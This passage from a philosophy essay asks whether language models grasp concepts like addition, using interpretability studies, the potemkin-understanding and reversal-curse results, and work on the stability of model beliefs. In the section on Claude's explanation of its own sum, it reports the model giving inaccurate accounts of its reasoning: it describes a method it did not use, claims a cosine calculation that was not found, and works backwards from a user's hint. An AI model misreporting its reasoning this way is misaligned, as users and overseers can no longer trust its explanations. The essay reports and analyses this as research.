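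Daniel Dennett suggested a different repair, that intelligence might require sensible replies from a system whose mechanism is compact enough to avoid this explosion in the number of cases. Block answers that anyone who adds this condition has accepted his conclusion, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system. The condition is also hard to state. If a system need only postpone the explosion for long enough, a version of the lookup machine with a vocabulary of, say, 850 words might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may also only postpone it.

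A use theorist who accepts the condition gives up the claim that systems with the same dispositions must have the same beliefs. She also has to admit that no conversation, however long, could logically guarantee that she is talking to something that believes what it says. But she can still hold that use settles which beliefs a system has, because the condition settles only whether it has any.

### How models add

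Real models fall somewhere between a lookup table and a textbook procedure, and researchers have studied this most closely for addition. Their main tool is patching, in which they run a model on one problem, save the activity of one part of the network, and insert that activity while the model works on another problem. If the answer changes in the expected way, that part helps produce the answer. They can also disable a part by setting its activity to zero.

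Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models on problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced a single component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far this lowered the probability of the correct answer, 158, and raised that of the other problem's answer, 38. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, copied the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text. Neurons at that position in the second half of the network's layers then built up the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers were enough for the model to answer correctly.

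Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is highly active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, for example. Roughly speaking, the score of each possible answer r is a sum,

score(r) = a₁v₁(r) + a₂v₂(r) + … + aₖvₖ(r),

where aᵢ is how active neuron i is and vᵢ(r) is how strongly it favours r. Suppose that one neuron favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers from 140 to 165, and a third favours answers that end in 8. None of them subtracts 68 from 226, but 158 is the only number that all three favour.

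Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they knocked out all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Some accuracy remained partly because other heuristics still favoured the right answer. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons favoured the correct answer slightly less strongly, so more heuristics wouldn't necessarily have helped.

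Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works out that the last digit is 5, since 6 plus 9 is 15. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers found that the model also used the last-digit step outside explicit sums, to predict the year of an academic reference. The reference was to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, so the year should be 1995. When they replaced the step for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998.

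Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains that the researchers trace steps through a "replacement model", which is easier to read but only approximates parts of the original. So they could have missed a more general mechanism for addition.

### Claude's explanation of its own sum

If someone asks Claude how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, it describes the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing it.

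Claude was wrong to present the school method as how it got the answer, but the method does justify the answer, because it shows that 36 + 59 is 95. For Brandom, such a justification can entitle a speaker to a claim that she first reached in another way. A chess player, for example, may see a good move at a glance and defend it with an analysis that she only does afterwards.

The mismatch shows that we can't find out how a model adds just by asking it. It doesn't show that Claude lacks the concept of addition, since fluent speakers of English know its grammar even if they explain it badly. We also can't always rely on the working that a model writes before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude did go through the intermediate step it described when it worked out the square root of 0.64. But they found no evidence of any calculation when it claimed to work out the cosine of a large number,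 and if the user hinted at an answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint.

Written working can still be part of how a model gets an answer, because each new token depends on the text so far. One could test this by changing a carried digit in the working and letting the model continue. If the final answer changes to match, the model is using the working. If it doesn't, the calculation is probably happening elsewhere.

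### Adding six months to August

A bag of heuristics can be better organised than the name suggests. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It does not move six places round a circle, although its internal states for the months form one.

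They tested this by patching part of the model's internal state around layer 18, about halfway through the network. When they took this state from the sum 6 + 8 and put it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", whatever the original question was. When they instead put the state from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, these patches into sums produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and they never made the model answer a sum with a month.

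Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of those in the layer, do most of the adding. When Feucht and colleagues disabled them, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. Disabling all the other neurons in that layer instead lowered it only to 86%. The model uses almost the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours.

The neurons belong to groups, and each group tracks the remainder when the sum is divided by a certain number T, which is 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. We can picture each remainder as a clock hand that goes round once every T steps. For the sum a + b, the hand points at the angle

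θ_T = 2π(a + b)/T.

For 18 + 4, the hands for 2, 5, 10 and 20 point to the remainders 0, 2, 2 and 2, which fit 22 but not 21 or 23. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues knocked out only these two, the model became more likely to give a neighbouring answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that models add with a single "Clock" algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues think the features it uses are only part of a wider mixture. Both descriptions could, to some extent, fit the same network. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 2 looks like a crude heuristic by itself, but it may belong to a group that reliably computes the last digit of any sum.

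The stray answer 114 leaves the same remainder as 14 when divided by any of those six numbers. A mechanism that tracked only these remainders couldn't distinguish them, so it would add and drop the hundreds. The whole model adds correctly past 100, so something else must supply the hundreds, and Feucht and colleagues think they probably missed some neurons. Looking inside therefore doesn't remove the choice between plus and functions like quus, since the function we find depends on how much of the network we include. Barman and colleagues also found that training can make a model's internal representations of numbers more orderly without enabling it to add longer numbers.

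### Local rules and general mechanisms in one network

Othello-GPT shows that a model can combine local rules with a unified picture of its subject. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and capture any line of the opponent's discs that they enclose between two of their own. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes training Othello-GPT, a small language model, only on lists of moves from Othello games. Nobody gave the model the rules or a picture of the board, and the game has far too many possible sequences of moves to memorise.

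Researchers could nevertheless read the Othello position from the model's internal activity. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the model represents each square as empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, edited this internal board, the model almost always predicted only moves that were legal in the edited position. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they all learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

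But Othello-GPT seems to work out the position piecemeal. Nikankin and colleagues mention research that also found many separate heuristics in this model, and the researchers' best guess was that each one handles a small part of the board. One rule might be that if a player has just moved to C4, and her opponent has a disc on D4 and she has one on E4, then D4 becomes hers. The researchers couldn't rule out that the model had also learned a single neat algorithm. Even if it hadn't, the many rules contribute to one internal board, which the model uses to choose its next move.

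Training can also produce something closer to a general procedure. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small model on 450,000 programs of 17 lines. A program might include the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q among irrelevant ones, and the model must then give the value of z. To do this, it has to trace z back to q, q to b, and b to 8. The longest chains had four steps.

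At first the model guessed digits and was right about 12% of the time. Then it learned to give the number in the first line, or sometimes the second, and its accuracy jumped to 56%. Much later it learned to trace the variables, and its accuracy on new programs rose above 99.9%.

To see how it did this, Wu and colleagues made a copy of each program with a different starting number, such as 3 instead of 8. They ran the model on both versions and transferred its internal activity at particular points along the chain from the altered run to the original one. The model then often answered 3. The transfers that worked showed that the number moved from line to line through the middle layers of the network. One attention head helped with both the second and third steps, as we would expect if the model applies the same operation repeatedly.

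However, when the answer was on the first line, the model still mostly used its old shortcut of taking the number straight from there. Its shortcut for the second line faded. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism "builds upon, rather than replaces" the earlier heuristics, and overrides them when they would give the wrong answer.

### Does a concept need a rule behind it?

One could conclude from the studies of arithmetic that a model means addition by "+" only if some part of it carries out a rule for adding. On this view, Llama has no determinate concept of addition, because its heuristics only agree with addition over a certain range, and nothing in them makes addition the standard by which its wrong answers count as mistakes.

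No logic gate in a calculator adds by itself, so it can't be a problem merely that none of Llama's heuristics does. But an engineer can prove that the gates together give the right answer for every pair of numbers the calculator can hold. Nobody has a proof like that for the heuristics, which might favour a wrong answer for some pair that nobody has tried. A use theorist can agree that this is a good reason to trust the calculator more, because what a model would do with an untried sum is one of its dispositions. She can treat discoveries about the mechanism as evidence of how the model would use "+", without treating the mechanism as part of what "+" means.

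Requiring a rule would also make meaning change strangely from one question to the next. The model that traces variables would understand a question about z when the answer was on line 5, but not when the answer was on line 1 and the model used the shortcut. People mix shortcuts and procedures too. Many adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to work out 17 × 24, and nobody thinks "×" means something different in the two cases.

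The opposite extreme is to hold that the mechanism doesn't matter as long as the pattern of use is right. Block quotes Michael Dummett as writing that we could attribute knowledge of a language to a Martian or a robot as rightly as to a person, "even though their internal mechanisms were entirely different". Block accepts the part about Martians. If they traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. If neuroscientists discovered that human arithmetic relied on a collection of heuristics, we would conclude that heuristics can be enough for someone to mean addition by "plus", rather than that nobody had ever meant it.

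This is a strong argument against requiring any particular mechanism, but it doesn't show that every mechanism is sufficient. If the mechanism is completely irrelevant, then a lookup table that gives the same responses as a chatbot believes whatever the chatbot believes.

It is more plausible to require that a system reuse the same internal states in many different pieces of reasoning. If a person stops believing that bats are mammals, her answers about fur, milk and zoo labels all change together. The lookup machine has a separate entry for each reply, so changing one entry would leave all the other conversations as they were. In Llama, by contrast, the same few neurons affect answers about sums, months, weekdays and hours. Claude also differs from the lookup machine. It answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, but when researchers at Anthropic replaced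 its internal representation of Texas with one of California, it answered "Sacramento".

Conceptual role theories about internal states, such as Block's, already imply something like this requirement. It excludes the lookup machine without requiring school arithmetic or a human brain. But the requirement is vague, because reuse comes in degrees, and it makes the criterion depend on more than use. Block also describes a harder case, a computer that produces a person's replies by calculating the movements of every particle in her body. The computer reuses the same few equations constantly, yet Block thinks it arguably isn't intelligent. That verdict is much less convincing than his verdict on the lookup machine. The calculation includes everything that happens in the person's brain, so altering one simulated memory would change many replies, much as altering the real memory would change hers.

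Looking inside a model can also show which part of a task it failed at. When asked which month is 20 months after October, Llama-3.1-8B fails to answer June. Its answer alone doesn't show whether it failed to add 10 and 20 or failed to turn 30 into a month. Feucht and colleagues took the model's internal state from month questions it had answered wrongly and transferred it into ordinary sums. The model then gave the correct total 63% of the time. In those cases it had added correctly but failed to turn the total into the right month.

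## When a model has only part of a concept's inferential role

Llama-3.1-8B can give the month that falls six months after August but not the one 20 months after October, so it can make only some of the inferences that go with the concept of a month. Anyone who thinks a word's content depends on its role in inference has to say how much of that role a speaker needs to mean what we mean by the word.

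### All of a word's inferences or only some

Suppose Ana knows that the platypus is a mammal that lays eggs, while Ben thinks that all mammals bear live young. When Ben hears that an animal is a mammal, he concludes that it doesn't lay eggs, but Ana doesn't draw that conclusion. If every inference contributes to a word's meaning, they mean different things by "mammal", so they aren't disagreeing when he says that no mammal lays eggs and she says that some do. On this view, Ben's word also changes its meaning when he learns about the platypus, so he can't say that his old belief was false.

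The view that every inference counts is a form of holism. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, holism seems to make communication and constancy of meaning impossible, because no two people share all their beliefs and nobody's beliefs stay the same for long. Fodor and Lepore presented this problem as part of a dilemma in *Holism* (1992). If only some inferences count, something has to distinguish them from the others. The obvious candidate is that they hold purely because of what the words mean, as "bachelors are unmarried" is supposed to. But Quine had argued that nobody can draw that distinction without already relying on a notion of meaning, which the theory was meant to explain.

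One response is to name a privileged core of inferences anyway. This is easy for "and", whose introduction and elimination rules are the natural choice, but much harder for "mammal". A small child can learn the word from dogs and cows without knowing the seemingly essential fact that mammals feed their young on milk, while a palaeontologist identifies fossil mammals by their jaws and ears. The inferences they share might be too few to distinguish mammals from other animals.

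Block and Harman have suggested that people don't need to share a meaning exactly, as long as their meanings are similar enough. We could try to measure this with a score,

S = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where mᵢ is 1 if both speakers make inference i and 0 if only one does, and wᵢ is how much that inference matters. Ana and Ben would score close to 1. But Fodor and Lepore object that counting shared inferences presupposes shared concepts. Ana and Ben both go from "it's a mammal" to "it has lungs", but this is the same inference only if they mean the same by "lungs". The weights also bring back the other half of the dilemma, since someone has to say why the inference to milk should count for more than the inference about eggs.

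Brandom's norms offer a third way out, and they fit partial mastery well because they allow Ben to mean mammal and still be wrong about what follows. But the norms have to be the ones that bind Ben, not just the ones he accepts, because he accepts the wrong inference about eggs. They presumably bind him because he is ready to be corrected. The philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts that he was mistaken. He could have been mistaken only if he already meant arthritis by the word.

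We can often leave the dilemma unresolved with people, because their partial mastery follows familiar patterns. We seldom meet anyone who can explain what a mammal is but can't tell whether a dog is one, so we can usually credit someone with the concept after a short conversation. But language models can have gaps where we wouldn't think to look.

### Defining a word without being able to apply it

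A teacher can find out whether a pupil knows what a haiku is without asking about every poem, because pupils get haikus wrong in only a few ways. One who thinks that the lines have five, eight and five syllables, for example, will write every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, built a test on this idea. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant string valid or invalid. If f\* is the correct interpretation and F is the set of interpretations that people actually have, then a set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every f in F,

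f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S implies f = f\*,

and no smaller set would do. So a person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if it answers a keystone correctly but gets other cases wrong.

This also explains why mathematics teachers don't worry that a pupil might mean quus. No pupil has ever meant it, so it isn't in F. We can't assume that the possible interpretations of a language model are limited in the same way.

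Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. They chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. A model that defined a concept correctly then had to say whether something was an example of it, produce an example that met certain constraints, or edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

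| Task | Wrong answers overall | Lowest for any model | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an example (guessing gives 50%) | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Produce an example | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit an example | 40% | 29% | 52% |

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and afterwards recognised that it didn't. Models that had correctly classified several examples as well as defining a concept did only modestly better on further examples than models that had only defined it.

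*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorise definitions for exams without being able to apply them. Educators call this "inert knowledge", and *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) gives the example of a language learner who knows how to form the present progressive but can't produce it in conversation. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the worry that their tasks were too hard by giving examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. The examples are persuasive about those particular mistakes, but they don't show how often people would fail. The post's guess is that people would do better than the models, which seems likely for rhymes and less obvious for game theory.

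The post also objects to how the study reports its results. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rates so that guessing would score 1. Their headline figure of 0.55 therefore means that models got about 28% wrong. The post also halves the figures in the other two columns, but those weren't doubled.

A more basic difficulty is that their definition does not allow for slips. If a model answers the keystone correctly and then misjudges a single poem, its f differs from f\*, and it counts as having potemkin understanding. People misjudge poems too. If F includes people's slips, a correct definition is not a keystone even for them. If F instead describes what people would say without slips, we should make the same allowance for models. An error rate of 40% is too high to attribute to occasional slips, but the definition does not distinguish it from a rate of 1%.

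Their other experiment tests more directly whether the models had a settled concept at all. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then had to say in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 about 2%, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. A model that consistently applied a slightly different concept would not contradict itself, so GPT-4o's contradictions suggest an unstable concept more than a deviant one.

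Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write new exam-style questions, answer them and grade the answers. The grades were wrong, or at odds with the answers, in about 31% of cases. In one, Claude correctly said that if your father's grandfather and my mother's grandfather were brothers, we are third cousins, but then graded that answer as wrong. The researchers count any such disagreement as a conceptual misunderstanding, but Claude may just have miscounted the generations. Millière and Buckner argue more generally that factors unrelated to a capacity can stop a model from showing it.

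*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes the gap between explaining and doing to the architecture of language models. It says they learn to describe a procedure and to carry it out along separate paths. If so, better training should leave the gap largely unchanged. Reasoning models contradict themselves much less often, which is some evidence against this, although DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the grading test than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering.

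### Facts that a model could use in only one direction

If Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Anyone who understands "is" in such sentences should be able to make this inference:

a = b ⊢ b = a

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on a fact in one order usually couldn't recall it in the other. They invented facts like the one about Hawthorne and trained GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each. When the description came first in training, the model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it supplied the description from the name 50% of the time and never supplied the name from the description. Given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than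 a random one. Larger models did no better, and neither did models that also saw other facts in both orders.

Berglund and colleagues found a milder version of this with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given her name.

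GPT-4 readily inferred "B is A" when "A is B" appeared in its context window. When it failed, it lacked access to the premise, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it meant something odd by "is". People have a mild form of the same trouble. Most of us are slow to recite the alphabet backwards, though Berglund and colleagues know of no difference in people as stark as 96.7% against 0.1%. An interpretationist might say that GPT-4 believed the fact about Pfeiffer for some purposes and not for others, which is a gap in its beliefs rather than in its concept of identity.

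They tentatively suggest that training on "A is B" adjusts the weights to make B more likely after A, but doesn't reward the model for predicting A from B. Later work supports the idea that the training method matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, got about 80% right on a reversal task where Llama got none. A different way of fine-tuning Llama raised its score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed facts. They also explain that more data alone doesn't solve the problem because most facts are rare, so even trillions of words will contain many of them in only one order. Training data usually includes well-known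 facts in both orders, so the curse doesn't show up for them.

### When beliefs interfere with logic

The word "all" has one of the simplest inferential roles in the language. "All A are B" and "all B are C" imply "all A are C", whatever A, B and C are. But people's reasoning also depends on content. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants judged whether arguments were logically valid. They accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker. Psychologists call such results content effects.

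Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave the same new problems to people and to models such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. One of their illustrations uses two invalid arguments of the same form. The first is that all students read and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. The second is that all students read and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. People often accept the first but are much less likely to accept the second. The models showed much the same bias, and tended to do poorly on the same problems.

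People make even more mistakes with "if". In Peter Wason's task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. To test the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other", you need to turn over D and 7. Most people choose 3 instead of 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. In a study that Lampinen and colleagues cite, even academic mathematicians got the abstract version right less than half the time.

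Mathematicians make mistakes with "if" too, but nobody concludes that they don't know what it means. A use theorist who requires a model to have the concept's whole inferential role would also have to deny that mathematicians have the concept. A theorist who requires less can point out that mathematicians see their mistake once someone explains it, and that they reason correctly with "if" every day in their work. The same two considerations apply to models, so a content effect alone shouldn't count against them.

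Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the cause inside GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They gave it "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and checked whether it scored C above B. The early layers favour B because B followed "all A are" earlier in the prompt. Other parts of the network detect that B has occurred twice, one attention head then lowers B's score, and later heads carry information about C forward. When the terms were letters, these parts were necessary for the model's performance and enough to reproduce it.

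These parts of the network were still enough for true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", but not for false ones, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Kim and colleagues conclude that the model has a general mechanism for such arguments, and that its stored knowledge contaminates this mechanism. Their evidence for contamination is mixed. If the mechanism does worse on its own than the whole model, other parts of the network must have been helping with the false premises, not just interfering. But changing the subject of the argument, say from pilots to another group, should make no difference, and it made almost none on average with letters but a clear one with words. In a newer small model, Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 100% with letters, 81% with true premises and 70% with false ones.

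The problem has since largely disappeared in leading models. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 arguments, half of them with made-up words such as "blargs" and "zimons". Six models got more than 95% right, including Gemini 2.5 Flash with 99.6%. Poddar and colleagues measured belief bias as how much more accurate a model was when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The difference was under two percentage points for the best four models, but 46.9 for Llama 3.2 3B.

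That last figure probably has little to do with belief. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions with made-up words as unbelievable, and their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and belief "agreed" were invalid, but only 20 of the 78 where they "conflicted". A program that rejected every argument would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, so it would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so it seems to have been rejecting nearly every argument.

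A similar change shows up on PrOntoQA, which *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) introduced. This program generates logic puzzles together with their proofs, and because it can always generate new ones, models can't have memorised the answers. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025), since withdrawn, compared the best models of December 2023 and August 2024 and found that progress had stalled. Any improvement came from hidden instructions to work step by step. By June 2025 the leading models were significantly more accurate, because they had learned to reason at length before answering. A conclusion about which inferences models can make may therefore hold for only a year or so.

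Smaller models can also be paired with a theorem prover. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a language model translates each sentence of an argument into logical notation, and the prover decides whether the argument is valid. The combined system applies "all" the same way whether or not a claim about pilots is plausible. The language model contributes only the translation, but translating "all" correctly in any sentence requires having much of the concept.

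### What would a model mean by "haiku"?

Suppose a chatbot tells us that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. We show it 100 poems that fit this definition and 100 whose middle line has eight syllables, and ask which are haikus. We also ask it to write some of its own.

The chatbot might accept nearly all the poems with eight syllables in the middle line, reject nearly all the others and write only poems with eight. This suggests a different concept of a haiku, but since the chatbot gave the right definition, the problem may be with "seven" or "syllable" instead. To find out, we would have to ask it to count syllables in lines unrelated to haikus. Holism matters in practice here, because we can rarely tell from one wrong answer which word is the problem. If the chatbot counts well elsewhere, we can show it a dictionary. If it then agrees that its haikus were wrong and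 changes how it writes them, it resembles Burge's patient, who meant arthritis even before being corrected. We should say that it means something else by "haiku" only if it keeps to its own rule, applies it consistently and doesn't treat ours as a correction.

The chatbot might instead accept 55 of the 100 correct poems and 45 of the others, and choose different ones when we ask again. Its use of the word then hardly depends on syllables, and there may be no fact about whether a given short poem falls under its concept. But if it never calls a novel or a limerick a haiku, and can tell us that haikus come from Japan and often mention a season, it still means a short poem of roughly that kind, with no definite boundary. Plenty of people probably mean no more than that. Many poets who write haikus in English also ignore the syllable count, so the count may not be the core of the concept.

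The chatbot's mistakes are most plausibly ordinary errors if it accepts 94 of the correct poems and 8 of the others, and if it mostly goes wrong on words such as "fire" and "every", whose syllables people count differently. It should also make fewer mistakes when it counts aloud, and treat a conflicting count as a reason to change its answer. Models can also miscount because they receive text as tokens rather than sounds.

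The similarity score can't distinguish these cases. A chatbot that gets every tenth question about haikus wrong at random and one that knows everything about them except how to count syllables could both score 90%. The first is unreliable on every topic, while the second can be relied on for the history of haikus but not for judging a haiku competition. Saying which parts of the role a model has is therefore more informative than saying how much of the concept it has. A model can sometimes get a missing part from elsewhere. A poet who has been deaf from birth can still write haikus by looking up the syllables in a dictionary, and so can a chatbot with a search tool, provided it knows when to look.

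## When answers change with the prompt: how stable the use is and whose it is

A chatbot may accept a poem as a haiku one day and reject it the next, although its weights haven't changed. Its trouble with syllables could explain this, but models also change their answers about things they know well. Goldstein and Levinstein think a crucial question about ChatGPT is whether its outputs are stable enough to be explained as promoting its goals. Some changes count against attributing a belief to a model, but we would expect others even from someone who has the belief.

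### Four reasons for a different answer

A passenger asks a chatbot how likely tomorrow's 8:15 ferry is to run, and it says 70%. Any of these could lead to a different number:

- Sampling is random, so when she asks again in exactly the same words, it says 60%.
- She asks how likely the company is to cancel the ferry, and it says 45%. The new wording shouldn't matter, and the answer should have been 30%.
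- She mentions that the forecast is for a storm, and it says 20%.
- A system prompt tells it to speak as an old sailor who thinks nothing ever stops this ferry, and it says 99%.

A chatbot that still said 70% after hearing about the storm would be steadier but worse, so we can't measure how firmly a system believes something just by counting how often its answers change. If the sailor and the chatbot are different speakers, the sailor's 99% may not be a change of belief.

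These cases can be hard to tell apart. A question about cancellation may suggest that the passenger has heard something, in which case a slightly gloomier answer would be reasonable. If repeated answers to each question range over 20 points, a gap of 10 points between two single answers may be due to chance. To find out whether the wording matters, we have to ask each question many times and compare the averages.

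### Random sampling and the F train

Hattangadi and Schoubye think random sampling is one sign that models don't mean anything. In their example, someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She says to take the F train from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street. She could have put this in many ways, but all of them would have expressed the same belief. The tokens a language model picks from needn't be ways of expressing the same belief, so it could recommend the F train to one user and invent a route for the next, with nothing in the context to explain the difference.

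It seems fairer to compare whole answers than single tokens. "You", "Take" and "The" are different first words, but all three can lead to the F train. If we sample 100 answers and sort them by the route they recommend, the chance that two randomly chosen answers agree is roughly

A = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²,

where p₁ to pₖ are the shares of answers that recommend each route. If 97 answers recommend the F train and three recommend the same wrong route, A is about 94%. If the answers are equally divided between four routes, it is 25%. The sampling argument establishes only that contradictions are possible at any temperature above zero, and these two models would be very different guides to the subway.

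Setting the temperature to zero would make the model give the same answer nearly every time, without changing its weights. Hattangadi and Schoubye would presumably still call that answer meaningless, so the randomness adds little to their case, which depends mainly on their other arguments about intentions.

People's answers vary too, especially when they are unsure. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked models to judge the probability of the same event repeatedly. The judgements varied most when their average was in the middle of the scale, and people's judgements follow a similar pattern. Some of this is inevitable, because a judgement near 0% or 100% has less room to vary. If Sita weren't sure which of two trains was running, she might recommend different ones on different days. Varied answers can therefore be a sign of an uncertain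 belief, though this doesn't excuse a model that recommends a train that doesn't exist.

Random picks can also affect what a model says later. *From Drift to Coherence* tests this by having a model answer the same multiple-choice question over and over. The model's own earlier answers contain no news about the question, so on average they shouldn't move its predictions up or down. If pₜ is the probability it gives to an option after t answers, then

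E[pₜ₊₁ | the answers so far] = pₜ.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, and would raise this to 80% after saying yes. It should then lower it to about 47% after saying no, so that the weighted average stays at 70% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 47% ≈ 70%). In the experiment, the predictions drifted at first, which violated this condition.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Interpretationists attribute beliefs to a system if doing so predicts its behaviour well enough. In September 2026 Smolin and Wilder tested how well attributing beliefs predicts the behaviour of nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three domains, and every case raised a question with two possible answers. The questions were whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease, whether a player was the werewolf, and which of two versions of a survey experiment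 had the higher average result.

They gave each model 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, on a five-point scale or by choosing a range. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to vote a player out of the game. The other 12 put four decision problems in three different ways. For example, a prompt might tell the model to say yes if the probability was above 20%, or that missing a werewolf was four times as bad as accusing an innocent player, or that it would win four points if the player was the werewolf and lose one if not. If p is the probability that the player is the werewolf, the bet is worth taking when

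4p − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 20%.

So a model that follows its instructions and maximises its expected score should give the same answer to all three.

Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a latent variable, which is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that affects what they do observe. Their method has four steps:

1. Assume that for each case the language model has a single degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1.
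2. Assume that every answer depends only on z and chance. Once we know z, the other 15 answers should be no further help in predicting the sixteenth.
3. Use one set of cases to estimate how z affects the answer to each prompt.
4. In new cases, hide some of the answers, infer z from the rest, and predict the hidden ones.

For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that the probability of "yes", P, depends on z as follows:

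ln[P / (1 − P)] = α + β ln[z / (1 − z)], with β > 0.

Here α determines where the model switches from no to yes, and β determines how sharply. Suppose β is 2 and the switch comes at z = 20%. The model then answers yes about 16% of the time when z is 10%, half the time when z is 20%, and about 75% of the time when z is 30%.

The most capable models were very predictable. Smolin and Wilder measured this with a concordance index, which is roughly how often the predictions put two cases in the right order. These models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. The predictions were much worse for the small models, which answered yes more often as z rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy.

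The method also worked for kinds of question it hadn't been fitted to. Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two of the three ways of putting a decision and predicted answers to the third, or fitted it to two domains and predicted answers in the other. For the best models, it still explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. A single reported probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

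Weaker models were more sensitive to framing. They often needed a higher z before they would say yes to a bet than to the same decision in other words, whereas the strongest models mostly treated the versions alike. A model that gives an event a 60% chance but refuses a bet on it at two to one seems to contradict itself. Smolin and Wilder suggest that its answers may still depend on one underlying belief, which it converts into numbers and decisions in inconsistent ways. (They add that refusing could also be ordinary caution about risk.)

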